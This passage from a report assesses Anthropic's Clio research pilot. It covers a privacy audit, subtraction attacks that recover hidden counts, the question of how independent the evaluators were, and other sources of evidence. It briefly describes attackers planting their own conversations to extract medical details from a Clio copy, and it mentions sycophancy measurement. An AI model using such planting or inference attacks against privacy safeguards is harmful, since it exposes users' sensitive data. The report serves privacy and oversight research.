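- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, such as a serious illness
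- attaching a sensitive fact to a small group, such as one religious congregation
- linking an organization to something confidential, such as an unannounced product

Anthropic based the imagined attacker on the "motivated intruder" in the UK data regulator's guidance, a competent person who will use any public source to identify someone. It assumed this person also had the best available AI models, and knew how Clio worked and what questions each study covered, but had no access to Anthropic's systems. The Imperial team received $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more.

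The team could not identify any users or cause any of the four harms. It did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description echoed wording from the software. This exposed nobody, since many unrelated people used the project. Anthropic still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to try the same linking method on future releases.

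Clio doesn't report a category with too few users, but Anthropic's threat model also describes how someone could work out the hidden count from the other categories. Suppose a cluster contains 100 conversations, and Anthropic reports that 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium. If "high" is the only other category, one conversation must have shown high frustration.

Anthropic doesn't consider working out a hidden count by subtraction a privacy violation in itself. A reader learns that one user was very frustrated but not who it was, unless the cluster describes such a narrow group that the person is recognizable. Statistical agencies often prevent this kind of subtraction by hiding a second count as well. If Anthropic also hid the 29% figure, a reader would know only that 30 conversations showed medium or high frustration.

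The audit didn't cover attackers who plant their own conversations. Annamalai and colleagues used this method to extract medical details from a local copy of Clio. Anthropic considers the attack impractical because outsiders learn the sampling dates only after a study. That argument is reasonable for a single pilot, but a program that sampled conversations on a regular schedule would be easier to target.

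### How independent the pilot was

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), about the outside organizations that assess its models, states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. By that standard, the pilot was only partly independent. The groups chose their questions, interpreted the results and had the right to publish. Anthropic chose the groups, made the final decision on what data to share, and ran and paid for the analysis, in which Claude, the product under study, did the grading.

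Payment is probably the smallest problem. Stanford's researchers had a university grant, and such a grant could probably cover Clio runs, even with many facets. METR's position is more complicated because it accepts free model access and usage credits from several AI companies, including Anthropic.

Anthropic's choice of partners matters more. It chose groups with expertise it lacked, but also ones it already knew and trusted to tolerate a pilot's problems. Researchers who hope for a second study have a reason not to offend the company. Nothing suggests that this softened the Stanford paper, which warns that people may lose skills and that AI may deepen inequality. But the public can't tell whether Anthropic would have accepted a harsher critic. An outside panel could choose the projects, much as Stanford researchers have proposed for early access to models.

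Two of the four grounds for review, accuracy and confidentiality, could also cause problems. A company could call almost any unwelcome interpretation inaccurate, though Anthropic reports using this ground only to correct descriptions of its method. A company can remove far more on grounds of confidentiality. In a separate project on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic can't as easily withhold an embarrassing result on privacy grounds, because its threat model states that unflattering findings, such as a large cluster of users who want advice on cheating on their partners, are not a privacy harm.

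The most serious weakness is that the groups couldn't measure how often Claude graded real traffic wrongly. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, a commentary by a privacy software company, similarly objects that researchers can't look at the source conversations when a category seems implausible. Anthropic has published the exact results each group received, so anyone can check the Stanford group's arithmetic, but not Claude's grades. Anthropic staff already check some graders against conversations that users have shared through the feedback button. Outside researchers could do the same under a confidentiality agreement. The shared conversations aren't typical, but they should resemble Claude's traffic more closely than WildChat does.

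The pilot also hasn't led to any reported change in how Anthropic trains, tests or releases Claude. Anthropic passed clusters showing misuse to its Safeguards team, as it does with its own studies. Anthropic found that the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time, and hasn't decided how far to expand it.

### Other ways to get evidence

Researchers can ask people to donate their conversations. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff and estimated that the staff completed tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without AI. METR treats such estimates as an upper bound on productivity gains. Researchers can read donated chats in full and ask donors what happened afterwards, neither of which Clio allows. But seven people at an AI research organization are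 not typical users, and donors may leave out conversations they find embarrassing.

Public collections such as WildChat let outsiders repeat and correct one another's work. They are useful for testing a method, but they give poor estimates of how common something is on ChatGPT or Claude because their users are so different from the people who use those services.

Transparency reports can cover a company's whole user base, but the company chooses what to measure and can stop reporting it. OpenAI, for example, reported sycophancy results for GPT-5 but included none in its August 2026 system card. Regulators could make such reports much more useful by requiring the same measures every year and having an auditor check the results.

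Experiments don't need a company's records, and they establish cause better than usage records do. The deactivation experiment is one example. In another, from 2025, METR randomly decided for each task whether experienced software developers could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them faster. Usage records alone would not have revealed this, because they contain no comparable tasks done without AI. The result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR says such trials are becoming more expensive because people now give up more by working without AI. Experiments also can't show how often something happens among millions of users.

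The law can give researchers access to a company's data without the company's invitation. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers can apply for non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to public health or elections. A national regulator checks that the applicants are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can protect the data. The company can object that access would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

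The EU wrote these rules with social networks, marketplaces and search engines in mind. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold, but the right of access depends on the Commission designating a service and deciding which parts of it the rules cover. Private chats are also more sensitive than most social media posts, so regulators may be reluctant to let outsiders read them. Regulators could instead require a company to run approved questions through a system like Clio. The regulator would then choose the researchers, and the conversations would stay with the company.
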